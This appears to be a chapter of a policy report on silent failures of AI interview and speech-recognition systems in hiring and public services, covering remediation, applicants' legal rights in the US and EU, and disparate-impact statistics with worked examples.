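Operators often discover a silent failure late. Suppose an employer learns in June that an April update to its speech recognition has been dropping short words, including "not". The employer needs to find out when the fault began and ended, which interviews used the faulty version, and what happened to those applicants. If the logs recorded a version number for every interview, it can list the affected interviews in minutes. Otherwise, it has to compare recordings from before and after the suspected date.

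An operator may not be able to reproduce the error by running the old software again. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4 in January, and an operator that has kept only the audio can't show what a retired model produced from it. The file has to include the transcript, summary and score that people used.

A random sample gives an estimate of how many applicants were affected. If 6,000 interviews used the faulty version, people might listen to 300 of them and find serious errors in nine. That 3% rate suggests about 180 affected applicants, though the true number could plausibly be from 80 to 340.

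Finding those applicants takes more work. Listening to all 6,000 ten-minute interviews would take 1,000 hours. It would be faster to transcribe the audio again with a different system and have people listen only where the two transcripts disagree about a fact that could change the result. If one interview in ten has such a disagreement and each check takes two minutes, the listening takes 20 hours. Two systems can make the same mistake, so the employer should also listen to a sample of interviews where they agree.

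Waiting for complaints is no substitute for checking the summaries. The Home Office's inbox for staff to report problems with its summaries received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth, while specialists who checked 203 summaries failed 45 of them. Applicants who never see their summary are even less likely to report an error in it.

The most urgent cases are those where harm can still be prevented. A clinic that finds a wrong allergy in a patient's history should phone the patient and correct every copy of the history before it looks for smaller errors. In asylum work, people facing removal from the country come first. An employer can start with rejected applicants for jobs that are still open, especially those who scored close to the pass mark.

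Someone who hasn't seen the old score should decide each case again. The operator should contact everyone whose result the error might have changed, including people who never complained, and explain the error in plain words. It shouldn't withdraw an offer from someone the error helped, since that person did nothing wrong and may have left another job.

If the vacancy is gone, the employer can't fully repair the damage, but it can offer the applicant an interview for the next similar job without a new application. It can also remove the faulty score so that it doesn't count against them again.

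## What rights the applicant has when the system fails

An operator can correct a record or offer another interview even when no law requires it. The applicant needs legal rights when the operator refuses or never notices the fault. Most of the relevant laws apply to decisions, and a crashed call or lost answer usually has no legal effect of its own, so these laws offer little until somebody has turned the applicant down.

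The two main exceptions are disability law, which applies as soon as a disabled applicant asks for a change to the process, and European data protection law, which lets people see and correct their data at any time.

| Law | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Software that materially influences decisions about jobs, benefits and other important services | Applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 |
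| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Larger businesses whose software replaces a human decision | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 |
| California civil rights rules on automated hiring | Discrimination and accommodation | In force since October 2025 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | Employers' use of AI, including in hiring | In force since January 2026 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring tools whose scores or rankings carry great weight | In force, with enforcement since July 2023 |
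| Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) | Employers with at least 15 staff, public offices, clinics | In force |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal data in the European Union | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Hiring systems, among others | Apply to hiring from 2 December 2027 |

Colorado's law fits AI interviews most closely, but some of it is still unsettled. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*, 2026), and it replaced an earlier AI law that never took effect. The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November. Two weeks later, Staney (2026) noted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, that the rules were not yet final.

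Enforcement may also start late. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the earlier law in April, and a federal court shielded violations from penalties until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. The order was about the old law, though Staney treats it as covering the new one. In the motion that led to the order, quoted in Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026), the attorney general also said he did not intend to enforce any replacement until the rulemaking was over. A candidate rejected in January may therefore have rights that nobody is enforcing yet.

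### Notice

Applicants are due notice before the software affects a decision, whether or not there is a fault or a rejection. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires an operator to tell people clearly that it uses covered software in a decision about them, and how to get more information. A prominent public notice or a link near the interview is enough.

California's privacy rules require more. The notice must explain, among other things, how the software works, what part a human plays and how the business would decide if the person opted out, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). An applicant who already knows about that alternative process is better prepared when the interview breaks down.

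In New York City, employers must notify candidates who live there at least ten business days before they use a covered tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. In Illinois, failing to give notice of AI use is itself a civil rights violation. The Illinois law refers to notifying an "employee", which leaves some doubt about whether outside applicants must be notified, although the uses it lists include recruitment and hiring.

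In the European Union, people who talk to an AI system must be told that it is one, unless this is obvious. This AI Act rule has applied since August 2026. From December 2027, employers will also have to tell candidates when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

None of these notices has to mention faults. The closest thing to a duty to tell applicants about a fault is in the GDPR's rules on data breaches, which cover accidental loss of personal data as well as theft. An operator that loses saved recordings through a security failure must tell the people affected if the loss puts them at high risk. If speech recognition never captured an answer, that probably doesn't count as a breach, because the operator never had the data to lose.

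### Accommodation or another format

Under the ADA, an employer must make reasonable accommodations for a qualified disabled applicant unless this would cause undue hardship. In an AI interview, that could mean typed questions, longer pauses, captions written by a person, or a human interviewer. Applicants normally have to ask for an accommodation, but they don't have to wait for the software to fail first. The employer may request medical evidence if the disability isn't obvious. An operator that switches anyone to text or a human interviewer on request, without asking why, goes further than the law requires and avoids most disputes over requests and evidence.

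Another part of the ADA comes close to covering the system's failure itself. It requires employers to choose and run tests so that the results reflect the skill being measured, not an applicant's impaired hearing, speech or movement. If speech recognition gets half of a deaf candidate's words wrong, a low score for customer service may reflect the candidate's voice rather than their skill. California's civil rights rules apply the same principle to automated assessments and may require an employer to offer an accommodation.

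Disability law does not give an applicant without a disability the right to another interview format when the system malfunctions. If the software fails to recognize the speech of one applicant with dysarthria and another with an unfamiliar accent, only the applicant with dysarthria has that right. The other might have a claim for national origin discrimination, but would have to show much more than a bad transcript.

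Public offices and clinics have a similar duty to communicate effectively with disabled people. A public office must also give primary consideration to the kind of help the person asks for. A benefits claimant who asks for a text interview because of a stammer therefore has a fairly strong case for getting one, even before anyone has decided the claim.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination, withdrew its guidance on AI and disability in January 2025, but the duties in the ADA did not change.

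### The D.K. complaint

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado and its partners filed a complaint with the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman known publicly as D.K. The complaint was against Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, and HireVue, which supplies video interviews.

D.K. worked for Intuit and had applied for promotion to a seasonal manager's job. According to the complaint, the company required an automated video interview on HireVue's platform and refused her request for captions written by a person. She took the interview, did not get the job, and received feedback that included advice to "practice active listening". The complaint alleges discrimination based on disability and race, partly because speech recognition tends to work worse for deaf speakers and for some dialects.

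Both companies deny the allegations. Intuit called the complaint meritless and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue's chief executive said Intuit had not used HireVue's AI assessment in this interview.

HireVue's denial matters a great deal to the claim that an algorithm scored D.K. unfairly, but much less to the claim about captions. If Intuit refused an accommodation that D.K. needed to follow the questions, it could have broken the law even if a person scored every answer. Intuit's denial is directly relevant to whether it refused, and the emails in which D.K. made the request and the company replied would probably settle more than any test of the software.

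Intuit's final decision may also matter less than it seems, because in 2020 the federal appeals court that covers Colorado ruled in *Exby-Stolley v. Board of County Commissioners* that a worker who was refused an accommodation doesn't also have to prove a separate harm such as dismissal. The worker in that case was an existing employee, like D.K., but outside applicants would have a good argument that the same reasoning covers them.

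Outsiders can't easily find out the complaint's status in December 2026, because federal law bars the EEOC from making such charges public while it handles them, and many end in private settlements. The alleged refusal and its alleged effect on the result should be treated as unproven unless an agency or court finds otherwise.

### Explanation

In Colorado, applicants have a right to an explanation after an adverse decision. The operator has 30 days to describe, in plain language, the decision and the software's role in it. It must also explain how the applicant can find out the software's name, version and developer, and what kinds of personal data it used. A rejected applicant could use the version number to find out whether others who had the same version had the same trouble.

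An explanation can also reveal a failure that the applicant would otherwise miss. If a candidate spent 40 seconds describing a difficult customer and then reads that she was rejected because she gave no example of one, she'll know that something is wrong.

Whether she gets that sentence depends on the detailed rules. The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required operators to give specific reasons, and a reference to "internal standards" wasn't enough. If the reason was a score, they had to disclose it, and if it was missing information, they had to say so and list what they still needed. The Department has since revised the draft, so the final wording may differ.

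The part about missing information would be especially useful after a fault, because it would stop an operator from treating five lost topics as five bad answers without the applicant finding out. But the Colorado Department of Law didn't require the operator to accept the missing information until the applicant asked for a human review. A vague but accurate reason, such as poor communication skills, could also hide the fault completely.

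The 30 days run from the decision, which is a problem when nobody makes one. Suppose a call drops, the file stays marked "incomplete" and the employer fills the job. The employer may argue that it never made a decision about the candidate. An example in the August draft counts against that argument, since it treats removing someone from the pool because of incomplete information as an adverse outcome. But the candidate has to learn of the removal first, and many people in the Greenhouse survey never heard back.

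European law gives people similar rights, spread across several laws. Under the GDPR, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a solely automated decision. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that this means an understandable account of how the system used the person's data, and that a mathematical formula is not enough.

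The AI Act's right to an explanation, which hiring candidates will have from December 2027, is wider in one way. It covers decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so an employer can't avoid it by having a recruiter make the final decision. Candidates can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but only if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right doesn't cover a malfunction that didn't affect any decision.

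### Correction

If the transcript has lost the "not" from "I have not worked nights", the applicant needs to correct a fact. The Colorado law lets her do this only after an adverse decision, and only if software covered by the law materially influenced that decision. The right excludes opinions, predictions, scores and protected evaluations, so she can correct her work history but not the score of 41 that the software calculated from it. She should ask for a human review at the same time, because correcting the history may not change the result by itself.

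Under the GDPR, applicants can ask for a copy of their data, including any recording of the interview, and have inaccurate data corrected, whether or not they were rejected. The operator normally has a month to respond.

This right also covers interview answers, to judge by a 2017 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice. Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, had failed an exam and wanted to see his marked script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. He couldn't use the right to correction to improve wrong answers afterwards, but the court said the data would be inaccurate if, for example, some of a candidate's pages had gone missing or the answers had been mixed up with someone else's. An interview record with two lost answers looks very much like a script with missing pages.

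California's general privacy law also lets Californians, including job applicants, ask larger businesses to disclose and correct their personal information. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the new rules on automated decisions don't mention correction.

Patients in the United States have a separate right under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, to ask a clinic to amend a wrong entry in their record. The clinic normally has to act within 60 days, and if it refuses, the patient can add a statement of disagreement. Colorado's new law mostly exempts clinics covered by HIPAA, except when they make employment decisions, so a patient whose allergy an AI interviewer misheard should rely on the federal right. Sixty days is far too long to leave an allergy recorded wrongly, and phoning the clinic will usually be quicker.

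Applicants can use all these rights only if they know or suspect that the record is wrong. Illinois's law on AI-analysed video interviews lets a candidate have the recording deleted within 30 days of asking. A candidate who suspects a fault should get a copy before asking for deletion, because the recording may be their only evidence.

### Human review

A rejected applicant in Colorado can ask for a person to review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the decision. They must also consider the available relevant primary evidence and not simply adopt the software's output.

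The interview recording is surely better primary evidence than a transcript written by the faulty software, but the law doesn't plainly require operators to keep the audio. They must keep the records reasonably necessary to show compliance for at least three years, and the law's examples are version numbers, change logs and notes on fixes. An operator could keep all of these and still delete the recording, the only file that would show what the applicant said.

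Under the adopted rules, as Staney describes them, the operator must confirm a request for review within ten days and finish the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in the review. Read strictly, that would stop the reviewer from running the recording through a better speech recognition system, which seems unfortunate, although they could still listen to it. If the employer takes the full 30 days to explain a rejection and another 45 to review it, the job may well be gone after those 75 days.

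If someone at the employer looked at a score, rank, classification or recommendation from the software before or during the decision, the rules also presume that it materially influenced the result. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so.

That rebuttal is less straightforward when the AI conducts an interview. A recruiter might ignore the AI's score but read its transcript carefully. If the software also produced the transcript, the recruiter has checked one output against another, and both may reflect the same error, such as a missing "not". Listening to the recording would be an independent review. Nobody has tested this argument yet.

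California defines automated decisions more narrowly. Its privacy rules apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Where the rules apply, the business must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

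Zweifel-Keegan describes a hiring exception under which a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out or appeal if it uses the software solely to assess ability to do the job, and the software "works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating". An AI interviewer that regularly loses answers arguably doesn't work for that purpose. This is one of the few cases where evidence of malfunction could give applicants a right they would otherwise lack, though one crashed call probably wouldn't be enough.

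Under the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can usually demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. An employer can't always avoid this rule by adding a human at the end. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives it draws strongly on it. The ruling could cover a recruiter who rejects everyone below a vendor's pass mark.

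British law now permits more automated decisions than the GDPR does, but people can still ask for human intervention and contest a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement.

The EU AI Act makes human oversight a duty of developers and operators, and applicants can't invoke it directly. Developers will have to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Operators will have to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A candidate whose interview is stuck in a loop would benefit if one of those people happened to be watching, but has no right to make them intervene.

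### Food-benefit interviews

American law requires a human to conduct some interviews from the start. Households that apply for SNAP food aid normally have an interview before the state decides whether they qualify. Federal rules require the interviewer to be a state employee hired under a merit system, which is a professional civil service process. Volunteers and contractors can't conduct the interview, with limited exceptions such as disaster aid.

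An AI interviewer that conducted the whole interview would therefore break the rule even if it worked perfectly. The voice agents in Arizona and Kentucky do not break it because they collect periodic reports from households that already receive benefits. Software can also book the interview or remind people about it.

The rule is older than today's AI and was mainly a limit on outsourcing. Unlike Colorado's law, it puts a responsible person in the conversation while the applicant can still correct a misunderstanding. But it doesn't ensure that this person has an accurate record, so a caseworker who relied on a bad automatic transcript after the call could make the same mistake as a recruiter.

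Human interviews can fail too. In 2024 a federal judge ruled in *Holmes v. Knodell* that Missouri had broken federal law with a call centre so overloaded that people couldn't get through for their SNAP interviews. The state had then denied many of them food aid for not completing an interview. The case is unusual because it centred on the failure of the interview system. Federal rules require states to tell households that they missed a SNAP interview and let them reschedule, but no such rule protects a job candidate whose call drops.

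A household that loses or is refused SNAP can ask for a fair hearing within 90 days. An official who wasn't involved in the decision then reviews the case, and the household can see its file and present evidence. A rejected job candidate has no comparable right. This protection takes staff time, and a state with too few caseworkers may leave hungry people waiting for a call that software could have made the same day.

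### Complaint

An applicant can always complain to the operator, and should do so quickly, before anyone deletes the recording. They can take the complaint further only if a law was broken, and a system fault alone usually doesn't break the law.

Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new law. If the office thinks a violation can be fixed, it must give the operator 60 days to fix it before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This requirement ends in 2030. Applicants can't sue under the law, but they keep any rights they have under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

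The attorney general is unlikely to pursue a single lost interview. In October the office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby that submitted the comments, found this promise too vague and wanted at least 12 months before the duties began. The Colorado General Assembly also gave the Department of Law only $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need less than half of one extra full-time post. A complaint may still be worthwhile, because several complaints about the same vendor could reveal a pattern that no applicant can see alone.

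Discrimination claims are stronger. A disabled applicant can file a charge with the EEOC, normally within 180 days, or 300 where a state agency also handles such cases, and can later go to court. Colorado's new law helps indirectly by requiring courts in state discrimination cases to divide fault between the operator and the software's developer according to their share of the blame. The law also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

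In New York City, candidates can complain to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection about a missing notice. In Illinois, they complain first to the state's Department of Human Rights, and the case may later go to court. The California Privacy Protection Agency and the state's attorney general enforce the privacy rules on automated decisions, and applicants can't sue under those rules.

Europeans have more options under the GDPR. They can complain to a data protection authority for free, go to court, and claim compensation for damage caused by violations of the regulation. Under the AI Act, they will also be able to complain to a market surveillance authority, which regulates such products.

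The AI Act's incident reports won't replace such complaints. From December 2027, the developer of a high-risk hiring system will have to report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days, and an operator that finds one must inform the developer and the authorities. "Serious" means events such as death, serious harm to health, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. A fault that systematically shut out deaf candidates could qualify, but one candidate's dropped call almost certainly wouldn't. Even when a report is required, nobody has to send the candidate a copy.

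### When the AI only collected the answers

Suppose the AI interviewer gives no score, but records the interview and passes a transcript to a recruiter. The candidate for the customer service job says she has not worked nights since March, and the transcript omits the "not". The recruiter wants someone with no recent night work and rejects her, so a person made the decision even though the software's error caused it.

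In Colorado, the candidate probably has no rights under the new law. It excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. It also excludes the use of software for these purposes if it doesn't produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. She therefore wouldn't be entitled to the explanation that might have revealed the error. The state's general privacy law also excludes people acting as job applicants.

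She could argue that the first exclusion doesn't fit an AI interviewer, because asking questions and choosing follow-ups is more than summarising. A transcript is also technically an inference, though lawmakers probably had conclusions about people in mind. That argument would be stronger if a summary added a conclusion about her, such as "available for night shifts only".

Her case would be stronger still if the software had ended the interview because her answer didn't meet a job requirement, as the Philippine firm's software sometimes did. Ending an interview this way classifies the applicant and limits what can happen next, even if the employer describes the software as a tool for collecting answers. Under Colorado's definition, an output can influence a decision by "constraining" it, so an applicant cut off because the software misheard where she lives would have a good case that the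 law applies.

The other American hiring rules leave similar gaps. New York City's law applies only if the system produces a score, classification or recommendation. California's rules on automated decisions don't apply if the recruiter was meaningfully involved, although the candidate could still use the general privacy law to see and correct the data a larger business holds on her. In Illinois she may be entitled to notice. None of these laws would require the recruiter to reconsider her application.

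In the European Union, the right not to face a solely automated decision wouldn't help her if the recruiter really made the decision. The AI Act might not help either, because it exempts some systems that only carry out a preparatory task, unless they profile people. She could still ask for the recording and the transcript, compare them, and have the missing "not" put back. These rights don't depend on who made the decision, so they are the most useful legal remedy for a silent failure, though they don't guarantee her another interview.

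There is a sensible reason to exclude simple tools. If employers had to explain and review every use of a transcript or spreadsheet, they would send out huge numbers of notices about software that did no harm. But the exclusion depends on what the software is meant to do, and a transcription error can change the result as much as a bad score. A narrower duty would cover much of this gap by requiring operators to give every applicant a copy of their transcript and a few days to correct it before anyone decides, whether or not the software scores them.

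| Right | Does a malfunction trigger it? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | No. It is due before the interview or decision | State, city and EU regulators; in Illinois, also applicants |
| Accommodation | No. It needs a disability and usually a request, but no rejection | The EEOC, state agencies and applicants in court |
| Explanation | No. It needs an adverse decision in Colorado, and a significant decision in the EU | Colorado's attorney general; EU authorities and, under the GDPR, applicants |
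| Correction | Yes in the EU, if the data are wrong. Also for larger Californian businesses and US health records. Colorado requires an adverse decision | EU authorities and applicants; in the US, mainly regulators |
| Human review | No. It needs an adverse decision in Colorado or a solely automated one in the EU. California may require an opt-out or appeal | Colorado's attorney general; California's privacy regulators; EU authorities and applicants |
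| Complaint to an authority | Only if the fault also breaks a law | The authority; applicants can also sue under disability law and the GDPR |
| Human SNAP interview and fair hearing | The interview is required from the start. A hearing follows a refusal, cut or other action on the claim | Hearing officials, the federal agency and, in some cases, the courts |

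## Measuring whether failures fall unequally

An applicant may be able to correct her own transcript, but she can't tell whether the software fails more often for people with her accent. Only the operator has the data to check. American employment law has a method for this, which courts and agencies developed for older kinds of tests. The federal government has largely stopped using it, but the statute it is based on is still in force, and any operator can do the calculations.

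### The legal test

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to an employer that required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither had much to do with doing the job well. The court ruled that this kind of discrimination, which lawyers call disparate impact, was illegal even if the employer meant no harm.

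Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that is otherwise hostile to such liability, sets out the test's three steps. First, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

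Measurement usually starts with selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a stage, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. This four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, because the Guidelines also allow a smaller gap to count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one not to count if the numbers are small.

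An employer can't defend a discriminatory interview by pointing to a balanced final result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that people rejected at one stage can challenge that stage, even if the employer offsets the disparity at a later one.

The impact ratio ignores how many people applied, so it needs a significance test as well. A common one is:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

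Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the groups had the same chance of passing, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. Courts often look for a gap of "two or three standard deviations", which means a z of two or three.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups take an AI interview. When the software works, 30% of each group pass. But it fails for 4% of group A and 20% of group B, perhaps because it handles group B's accents badly. The employer rejects everyone for whom the software fails.

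| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Interviews that failed | 40 | 200 |
| Interviews that worked | 960 | 800 |
| Applicants who passed | 288 | 240 |
| Selection rate, all applicants | 28.8% | 24.0% |
| Selection rate, working interviews only | 30.0% | 30.0% |

The impact ratio is 24.0 / 28.8, or 0.83, so the interview passes the four-fifths rule. But z is about 2.4, so a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time. An employer that checked only the ratio would miss a difference that a court could take seriously.

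Counting only the completed interviews gives a ratio of exactly 1.0. That figure helps check whether the scoring treats the groups alike, but it leaves out the 240 people whose interviews failed, five out of six of whom are in group B.

The pass rate makes no difference to the ratio here, because it is the same for both groups and cancels out:

Impact ratio = (1 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.04) = 0.83

The ratio falls below 0.8 only once group B's failure rate passes about 23%, so nearly a quarter of the group could lose their interviews to faults without triggering the four-fifths rule.

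The problem is much easier to detect by comparing the failure rates themselves. For failure rates of 4% and 20%, z is about 11. With only 100 people in each group, the selection rates would no longer differ significantly (z = 0.8), but the failure rates still would (z = 3.5). An operator can also make this comparison before deciding anyone's case.

Silent failures are harder to separate from ability. Suppose another 100 people in group B finish the interview, but their transcripts are so badly damaged that only 10% of these people pass, instead of 30%. Group B then has 220 passes and the ratio falls to 0.76. The completed interviews alone would show a pass rate of 27.5% for group B and 30% for group A, and an employer who didn't know about the damage might conclude that group B was slightly weaker.

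A retake can remove the gap from the original example, but only if it works and people take it:

| What follows a failed interview | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 28.8% | 24.0% | 0.83 |
| A working retake, which half of those affected take | 29.4% | 27.0% | 0.92 |
| A retake for everyone with the same software, which fails as often as before | 30.0% | 28.8% | 0.96 |
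| A working retake for everyone | 30.0% | 30.0% | 1.00 |

The retake has to be open to everyone whose interview failed, whatever their group. The 1991 law bans employers from adjusting test scores or using different pass marks by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, so they can't make up for the faults by lowering the pass mark for group B.

### Small groups and combinations of groups

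When a group has few applicants, one or two results can change its impact ratio a lot. If three of 20 people in a small group pass, their selection rate is 15%, compared with 28.8% for group A. That gives a ratio of 0.52, which looks bad. Two more passes would raise it to 0.87. The difference isn't statistically significant in either case, but this doesn't show that the software treats the group fairly, because a test on 20 people could easily miss a serious fault. The employer can combine several months of interviews, provided the job and the software stayed much the same. It can also listen to all 20 recordings, which is more useful than running another significance test.

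Combining groups can also hide unequal failures. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply from each of groups A and B, and the software fails for 28% of the women in group B and 4% of everyone else. The employer selects 30% of the applicants whose interviews work and none of the others. The impact ratio is 0.875 both for group B as a whole and for women as a whole, so both pass the four-fifths rule. But the selection rate for women in group B is 21.6%, which is 0.75 of the rate for everyone else and below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

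Checking every combination of sex and race raises the risk of false alarms. With 14 combinations, an employer might compare 13 of them with the one that did best. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be about half. A surprising result for one combination is therefore a good reason to check that group's recordings and failure logs, but alone it is weak evidence of bias.

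### Missing demographic data

An operator can't calculate any of this without knowing who belongs to which group. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, points out that the Guidelines require employers to keep enough demographic data to assess disparate impact. But according to Foley & Lardner's *With the EEOC Poised to End EEO-1 Reporting, What's Next for Employers?*, employers can't compel employees to state their race, ethnicity or gender, though they may record an observer's impression instead. In a telephone interview, the observer would have only the applicant's voice, which is a poor guide to race.

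Employers should ask demographic questions when people apply and keep the answers away from whoever assesses the applicants. If the questions come at the end of the AI interview, people whose calls crash will never reach them. In the worked example, all 240 failures would then go under "unknown", and the remaining data would show a reassuring ratio of 1.0.

Even complete data may not include the characteristic that causes the failures. American forms record race and ethnicity but not accent, so someone who grew up in Vietnam and someone whose grandparents did are both listed as "Asian". If a fifth of a group have a strong accent, and the software fails for 24% of them and 4% of the rest, the group's overall failure rate is 8%. Compared with a group whose failure rate is 4%, the whole group's impact ratio is 0.96, but the ratio for those with the accent is 0.79. An operator can look for such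 differences by comparing failure rates across levels of speech recognition confidence, or by asking volunteers about their first language.

### Why disability claims don't depend on group statistics

The ADA bans tests that screen out an individual or a class of people because of a disability, unless the employer can justify them. One deaf applicant can therefore bring a claim even if nobody else had the same problem. According to HR Dive, the D.K. complaint alleges that the interview screened her out or tended to, and both companies deny this.

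Group statistics would be a bad test of whether the software fails disabled applicants. If it can't handle the speech of five out of 100 disabled applicants but works normally for the other 95, the group's impact ratio is still about 0.95. A wheelchair user and someone with severe dysarthria have little in common for speech recognition. Employers also generally can't ask about disabilities before making a job offer, so most wouldn't have the data.

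### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers publish impact ratios. Before an employer uses a covered hiring tool, an independent auditor must have tested it within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor bases the ratios on the "scoring rate", the share of each group who score above the median for the whole sample.

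Such an audit could easily miss failed interviews. The city's rules allow auditors to calculate selection rates from everyone who applied, which would give 0.83 in the worked example. But someone whose call crashed may have no score, so an audit of scoring rates would probably leave them out and report a ratio near 1.0. The median can also be far from the pass mark, so an employer that accepts only the top tenth of applicants learns little from knowing who was in the top half.

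The audits don't have to cover age or disability, test for statistical significance, or check whether scores predict job performance. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and for people of unknown sex or race they report only how many there are. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on data from other employers, whose applicants may have different accents and phone lines. There is no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.5 can pass through the whole process, although publishing that figure would invite lawsuits.

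Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. A missing report doesn't prove a violation, because the law covers only tools that carry great weight in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance".

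The city has not checked compliance thoroughly either. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years, which is to be expected, since candidates can't easily complain about an impact ratio that hasn't been published.

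### Do interview scores predict job performance?

An impact ratio doesn't settle a legal claim, because the employer can still defend the interview as job-related. The main support for that defense is evidence of validity, which shows that the interview measures what the employer uses it to measure. The Guidelines accept three kinds. An employer hiring for customer service could show that scores correlate with later performance (criterion-related validity), that the interview has candidates handle realistic complaints (content validity), or that it measures a trait important for the job, such as patience (construct validity).

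Human interviews can predict job performance moderately well. In a 2022 reanalysis of earlier research, the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated an average correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews, in which everyone gets the same questions and is scored the same way, and 0.19 for unstructured ones. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An AI interviewer that follows a fixed guide resembles a structured interview, which is some reason for optimism but not evidence that its scores predict performance equally well.

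There is little direct evidence about AI scores. People hired after AI interviews in the Philippines did well, but human recruiters scored those interviews. At micro1, an expert agreed with nearly all of the software's skill classifications, but this does not show whether highly rated people went on to work well. Zhao and Wei warn that a system's success at a recruitment task does not establish that it is valid for selecting employees. None of the 40 works they coded evaluated usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together.

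Faults reduce validity by making scores less reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between applicants, as opposed to error. Random error weakens the link with performance by a known amount:

Observed correlation = error-free correlation × √reliability

Suppose applicants' true abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points and ordinary interview error has a standard deviation of 5. Reliability is then 10² / (10² + 5²), or 0.80. If an error-free score would correlate 0.47 with performance, the actual score correlates 0.42. Now suppose software faults double the standard deviation of the error to 10 points. Reliability falls to 0.50 and the correlation to 0.33, so the interview loses about a fifth of its predictive power even though its questions are the same.

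In Privacy International's test of Talenteria, the same script scored from 4.9 to 6.0. Repeating one script can't give a reliability figure, because reliability also depends on how much real applicants differ from one another.

If the extra error affects only one group, the impact ratio can make the wrong group look disadvantaged. Suppose groups A and B have the same spread of ability, the errors are 5 points for A and 10 for B, and the pass mark is set so that 30% of group A pass. About 34% of group B will pass, because larger errors push more people over a mark that is above the average. The software passes more weak applicants from group B, but it also rejects more of the strong ones. An applicant 10 points above average has an 80% chance of passing in group A and only 66% in group B.

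Many faults lower scores by losing answers, and the impact ratio can detect them. To detect errors that raise some scores and lower others, the operator has to measure reliability separately for each group, for example by having people score a sample of recordings without seeing the software's scores.

### The search for a less harmful alternative

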